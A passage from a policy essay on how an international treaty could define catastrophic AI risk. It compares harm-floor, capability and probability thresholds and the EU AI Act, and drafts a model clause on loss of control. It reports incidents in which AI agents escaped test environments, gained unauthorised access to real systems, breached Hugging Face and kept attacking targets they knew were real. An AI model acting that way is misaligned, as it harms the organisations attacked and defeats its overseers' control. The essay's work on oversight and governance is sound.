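| Hugging Face breach (the two companies, July) | Yes for High, undecidable for Critical | Yes | No | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test (AISI, July and August) | Undecidable | Yes | No | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Anthropic's faster research (Anthropic, November) | Yes | No, as it concerns research | No | No | Undecidable |

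The realised-harm column is the easiest to fill in but the least useful to a body trying to prevent harm. Changing the floor to another plausible level, such as five deaths or $100 million, would probably not have changed the answers.

Nearly all the clear positive answers are in the capability columns, but those columns differ in three of the five rows. Mythos Preview is the most informative case because nothing about the model explains the difference. If the definitions shared the same wording, the two April models would get the same answer. But a shared wording for cyberattacks would not cover Anthropic's research at all, so one good threshold is not enough.

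The probability column has no answers mainly because nobody had made the estimates when they were needed. Making them would have been hard but perhaps not hopeless. The day before it announced the breach, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. With the breach and AISI's incident, that makes seven incidents disclosed in one year.

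If each such incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a disaster above the floor, seven a year would mean a combined annual chance of about 1 in 140. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the combined annual chance would be about 1 in 1,400, which is under the limit even before dividing it among models. So the count of incidents is now good enough to be useful, and the disagreement is about how often a small incident becomes a large one.

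The evidence nearly always came first from whoever was running the model. AISI published its account a week after discovering the problem. OpenAI went public a day after finding the link between its agents and Hugging Face, but eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The delay was in recognising what the evidence meant, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company "discovers" an incident would have done little to shorten it.

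### How much four events can show

The four events are a small, non-random sample. They all come from two developers and one government institute that chose to publish what went wrong. A company that looked less carefully, or kept quiet, would not appear in the table. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered in August that it had missed a fourth, from January. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

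None of the events involved biological weapons, which are harder to test for, so the capability columns might look much worse in a year with a close call in biology. The selection is also unfair to the realised-harm clause. Its five negative answers are all correct, but none of the events was an AI catastrophe, so they could not show whether the clause would correctly identify one.

A defender of a high harm floor could go further and argue that an international body *should* have done nothing. Hugging Face contained the breach, a volunteer refused the malicious code, and AISI stopped its test within an hour. An organisation that needs weeks to convene could probably have added little. National lawmakers also reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cited the breach. A body that treated every security failure as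 a potential catastrophe would exhaust its staff and its members' patience.

This argument is persuasive against shutting models down. None of the events would have met the requirement in Anthropic's draft bill that a catastrophe be imminent, and even a much looser rule might not have justified shutting down a widely used model. The argument is weaker against investigating incidents, because small ones are worth studying if they have the same causes as large ones. The main disagreement is over whether they do. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, which suggests that the danger was mostly confined to tests. But in replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, several models kept attacking after learning that their targets were real, which suggests that it was not.

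Even a body that only asked questions would have needed early notice. If it had learned on 5 July that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's internal services, it would have had two days before the cyber tests resumed, too little time for any international organisation. It would have had six weeks if it had been told in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission.

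## Writing one definition for an international mandate

Capability thresholds gave the clearest answers about the events of 2026, but nobody could say how much risk each threshold allowed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. Society, usually through a regulator, decides how much risk is tolerable. Researchers then model how a capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would pass that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers action.

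US nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to judge whether existing plants need new general requirements, so the risk limit shapes the rules that every operator follows.

### One limit from start to finish

Suppose, with invented figures, that governments will accept an added yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that AI causes a blackout that kills more than 1,000 people. Ten models are capable enough to matter, so each one's share is 1 in 10,000. Assessors then estimate three numbers for a model that anyone can use:

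- Attackers would use it against a power grid 20 times a year.
- An attempt on a real utility is 200 times less likely to succeed than an attempt on the testers' replica network.
- One successful takeover in 50 causes a blackout that deadly.

If the model succeeds on the replica at rate *r*, the added yearly chance is about 20 × (*r* ÷ 200) × (1 ÷ 50), or *r* ÷ 500. This chance reaches 1 in 10,000 when *r* is 5%. The capability threshold is therefore a 5% success rate, which testers can rule out if the model fails 72 times in a row.

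An error at any step moves the threshold:

| What the assessors got wrong | Correct threshold |
|---|---|
| There are 20 such models, not 10 | 2.5% |
| Attackers try 60 times a year, not 20 | 1.7% |
| Real utilities are only 20 times harder to attack than the replica | 0.5% |
| One takeover in 150 is that deadly, not one in 50 | 15% |

Errors in the three estimates also multiply. If all three are three times too low, the correct threshold is about 0.2%, and testers would need almost 2,000 failures to rule it out. If all three are three times too high, the correct threshold is 135%, which no model could reach. The assessors may also have left out a path, such as a weaker model that coaches amateurs, and the testers may not get the model to perform at its best.

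A body that estimated each model's risk separately would face the same errors every time, and a developer would have a financial stake in each result. A correction to a shared threshold applies to every developer at once.

Drafters who set a capability threshold without estimating the risk are still choosing how much risk to accept. Raman and colleagues observe that capability thresholds can contain an implicit tolerance for risk. With the figures above, a pass mark of one success in ten means accepting an added annual risk of 1 in 5,000, even if nobody has calculated it.

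Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform the capability threshold but not to determine it. Whoever sets the threshold might keep it where it is, despite an unfavourable risk estimate, because the capability has large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. That discretion is sensible while estimates are this poor, but lobbyists would concentrate their efforts on it, so the body should have to publish its reasons. Koessler and colleagues also suggest comparing some decisions with the risk limit directly, in case the capability thresholds miss something or go out of date.

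### The European Union's combination

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk already combines capability, outcome and probability. *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A "systemic risk" is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

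Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model can come under stricter rules if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, and this compute threshold saves time.

A treaty could usefully copy that presumption, because it is easy to check and leaves the developer to show that its model is harmless. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice assumed that these rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the European Commission to update the threshold,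 look at measures other than compute, and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum level of harm. *Recital 110* gives major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples, but also the spread of false or discriminatory content. The EU can manage such breadth because it has a parliament and courts where the definition's limits can be disputed. Few governments would give a new international body authority over false content.

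More surprisingly, Article 3 leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If the exemption applies, the EU's definition may not cover part of the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased prototype.

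The code of practice is voluntary, but it links risk to capability. A company that signs it estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including four named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each of these four, the company defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one its model has not yet reached. It adds a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements and failed safeguards, and forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

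This is close to the order that Koessler and colleagues propose, except that each company decides for itself what risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must fix their criteria in advance, so they can't become more tolerant just before a release. But two companies that do this can still tolerate very different risks.

The European Commission can act before any harm occurs. It can request documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, if necessary through independent experts and with access to the source code. The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending an alert under Article 90, either about a concrete risk or because a model seems to meet the conditions for the stricter rules. The Commission can ask a company to reduce the danger under Article 93 if an evaluation has raised "serious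 and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

"Serious and substantiated concern" is a good standard for a treaty to borrow because it requires more than suspicion but does not require the harm to be imminent. Oddly, the Act applies it only to repair, the milder measure. The only stated condition for a recall is that it be "necessary and appropriate". A treaty should require at least as much evidence for a recall as for a repair.

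### Three rival designs

Some people would not combine the definitions. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². States would have to declare any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so small secret projects would be impractically slow.

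Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, a much firmer presumption than the EU's.

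The great advantage of this design is that inspectors can check compliance before a dangerous model exists. But fixed limits weaken as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a legal training run could within two years match a run more than twice the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Inspectors would have to check that mostly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, so the design loses part of its advantage.

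The draft also came before models such as OpenAI's Astra, which can attack well-defended real systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that this would be more invasive. Models have arguably already reached that point for cyberattacks.

Red lines don't rely on compute or probability. A prohibition is easy to explain, and a developer can't get around it by lowering an estimate. One precedent is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. As Scher and colleagues point out, that wording doesn't stop someone from making such a weapon by accident. This matters for AI because dangerous abilities often emerge from general training for other purposes.

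An AI red line would therefore have to prohibit the ability itself, whatever the developer intended, and the developer would have to show that its model lacks it. No number of failed attempts can show that the chance of success is zero, so the standard of proof would still have to specify how low that probability must be for the model to count as lacking the ability.

The last alternative is to regulate only how people use models. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, says that international agreements can't bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry, so countries without a frontier developer will achieve more by governing how people deploy models. These countries could also start soon, since four in five of the public bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. For example, a bank supervisor can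 already ask how a bank uses a model.

Schwab and colleagues object that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every product built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any product, so a regulator overseeing how AI is used would have had nothing to inspect.

| Design | Can an outsider verify it? | How could someone manipulate it? | Does it work before harm? | What does it miss? |
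|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit turned into capability thresholds | The test, yes; the estimates behind it, partly | Lobbying over estimates, weak testing | Yes | Paths that nobody modelled |
| EU systemic risk | Compute, yes; "significant impact", with difficulty | Keeping a model in research, choosing a generous tolerance | Yes | Perhaps unreleased models |
| Limits on training compute | Yes, for large sites | Better algorithms, hidden research | Yes, even before training | Models that already exist |
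| Red lines | A breach, yes; compliance, never fully | Reading the prohibited ability narrowly | Yes, if someone tests | Everything not on the list |
| Regulation of uses | Yes, by existing regulators | Moving to a country with laxer rules | Sometimes | Danger inside the developer, and criminals |

The first design seems the best basis for a mandate, with compute used to decide which models to test first. It also needs a power to deal with what the modellers missed.

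### A model clause

The draft below assumes a treaty body called the Agency, a Technical Committee of 15 specialists and a Council of member governments. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

> 1. "Catastrophic AI risk" means the risk that an AI model will materially contribute to an incident, or to related incidents within twelve months, killing or seriously injuring more than 1,000 people or causing more than $100 billion of economic damage. It includes the risk of loss of control.
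>
> 2. The Agency may use its powers under Article 2 when a test shows that a model has a capability listed in Annex A, or when the developer cannot rule that capability out by the method in Annex A. This applies whether or not anyone has released the model.
>
> 3. The Committee shall set each threshold in Annex A at the level where, on its published estimate, a model would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of harm above the amounts in paragraph 1. If it cannot make an estimate, it shall use expert judgement and publish its reasons.
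>
> 4. If the Agency has specific evidence of a catastrophic AI risk that Annex A does not cover, and the harm could come too fast for the ordinary procedure or be hard to reverse, it may inspect the model and delay its release for up to 60 days. The Committee shall vote within that time on whether to amend Annex A.
>
> 5. "Loss of control" means that a running model acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it and nobody has a practicable way to stop it. The Agency shall receive all reports of such events and of the warning signs in Annex B, and shall lead the international response, even where another body also has authority.

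Article 2 would contain graded powers, so that an inspection needs less evidence than a halt.

### The likeliest disputes

A developer will argue that its model did not "materially contribute" to an attack because the attackers could have found the same help elsewhere. Annex A should therefore set a fixed date, such as the end of 2023, for judging what help was available elsewhere.

The phrase "related incidents within twelve months" is ambiguous. If three gangs use one model to attack hospitals, it is unclear whether their victims count together. Treating incidents as related when they involve the same model or the same attackers would settle most cases.

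Large and small countries will disagree about the amounts in paragraph 1. A country that produces $2 billion a year could lose a decade of output and still fall $80 billion short of the floor, so it will want an alternative floor based on national output. Large countries will worry that this alternative would let the Agency intervene in events that matter to only one member.

Companies will object to the phrase "cannot rule that capability out" because nobody can prove a negative. For cyberattacks, a preset number of consecutive failures, such as the 72 above, is enough to answer this objection. Tests in biology need volunteers, so the negotiators would have to accept a weaker or slower standard there.

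The governments that host the leading developers will probably object most to the phrase "whether or not anyone has released the model", because it would open their companies' most secret work to foreign inspectors. But without it, the Agency would have no authority over an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face breach. These governments will also want to protect military projects, which a separate article should address.

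The phrase "on its published estimate" should not let a developer challenge the estimate whenever the Agency acts. Otherwise every case would become a dispute about the probability of catastrophe, and using a capability threshold would have no advantage. A developer should be free to dispute whether its model has the capability. If it thinks the threshold is wrong, it should petition the Committee, and the existing threshold should apply in the meantime.

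One weakness of the 1 in 10,000 figure is that it applies to each capability separately, so a model just below four thresholds could add a total risk of almost 1 in 2,500. The Committee could address this by also listing combinations of capabilities.

*"Specific evidence."* Governments will fear that the Agency, or a rival with influence over it, might use paragraph 4 as a pretext, so the paragraph covers only fast or irreversible harm. The EU's code also uses these two features to describe systemic risks. The ordinary procedure can handle slow, reversible dangers. A developer should get compensation if the evidence proves worthless, and a delay in publishing weights should last until the Committee votes.

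### Wording loss of control

Paragraph 5 has no harm floor, because the harm from a loss of control may be impossible to count until it is too late to prevent. The EU's code describes the danger as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers every model with published weights, since nobody can shut down all the copies. The draft therefore refers to a running model and the people responsible for it. A criminal who runs a copy to attack a hospital controls that copy, and that case falls under paragraph 2.

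People will disagree about what "practicable" means. Governments could in theory stop almost any model by switching off enough data centres, but if that would also shut down hospitals and banks, most people would say that governments had lost control. The Agency needs the final word on what is practicable, at least provisionally, because the disagreement would arise during the emergency.

By the time a model fits the definition in paragraph 5, a disaster has already happened, so the clause needs earlier triggers. Annex A would list capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to outside computers or to evade monitoring. Annex B would list events. The most useful might be a model gaining access to computers, accounts or money without permission, and the people responsible not ending that access within 24 hours.

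Time is counted from when the access begins, so a developer gains nothing by failing to notice it. This wording would have covered the Hugging Face breach and the fake accounts in AISI's test, and probably also the first warning signs at OpenAI in late May. It would also cover many trivial cases, such as an agent that stays logged in to the wrong database over a weekend. That is tolerable if such cases lead only to a report and perhaps some questions.

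The duty to report should fall on whoever is running the model, including a government tester such as AISI.

The mandate needs to state explicitly who is responsible for a case, because an escaped model may be a computer crime, a data breach and a threat to national security all at once. The police, the data regulator and the intelligence services could each reasonably leave it to the others. Schwab and colleagues found that the countries they studied mostly send reports of AI incidents through channels built for other purposes. Under paragraph 5, the Agency has the case from the start, and it should keep the case until another body accepts it in writing. Each member state should also name one office that answers the Agency's calls at any hour.

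"Lead" should mean that the Agency keeps the record, warns other countries, coordinates the technical work and decides when the developer may resume. Arrests and searches would stay with national authorities, because governments won't let an international official command their police.

### Changing the list

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold at once if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it, and every council member has a veto. The council's only initial members are the United States and China. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, compared with every five years under the nuclear and biological weapons treaties.

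The veto makes the limits hard to weaken, as Scher and colleagues want, but just as hard to strengthen. If a Chinese company were about to exceed a proposed new limit, China could wait 30 days, and the United States could do the same for an American company.

Three years is also too long to leave a list of capabilities unrevised. If a capability doubled every four months, to take a hypothetical rate, it would grow 512-fold between conferences. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but at the same rate a capability would still grow 64-fold in two years.

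The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better pattern, because it has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. An AI treaty could go further and make it easier to add a danger than to remove one:

| Change | Who decides, and by what vote | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Add a capability or tighten a threshold | 10 of the Committee's 15 members, unless two-thirds of the Council object within 30 days | Every six months |
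| Remove a capability or loosen a threshold | 10 of 15, and two-thirds of the Council | Every six months |
| Make an emergency addition | The Agency's director, for 60 days, after which the Committee must confirm it | At any time |
| Change the harm floor, the 1 in 10,000 or the Agency's powers | The member governments, with a veto for the main host states | Every three years |

If no country may have more than two nationals on the Committee, the six votes needed to block an addition must come from at least three countries, and the ten needed to pass one from at least five. No state could do either alone, though a large one could put pressure on its allies.

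A state might also try to add abilities to the list that only its rivals' models have. The published estimate is some protection, since the Committee would have to explain how the ability could lead to harm above the floor. Another protection would be to require any state that proposes an addition to first let the Agency test models from that state's companies for the ability. Entries should also lapse after three years unless eight members vote to keep them. Keeping an entry would take fewer votes than adding one, so a small group couldn't remove a real danger from the list by waiting for its entry to lapse.

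The weakest point of this scheme is that countries have no veto over which capabilities are listed. The United States and China would each have a veto over how much risk to accept and what the Agency may do about it, but specialists would determine which capabilities reach that level. Both countries may refuse these terms, and Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without them, which is surely right. As a fallback, a host state could be allowed to suspend a new entry once, for six months, with published reasons. At the same invented rate, the capability would grow almost threefold in that time, which is a serious drawback, but a smaller one than that of a permanent veto.
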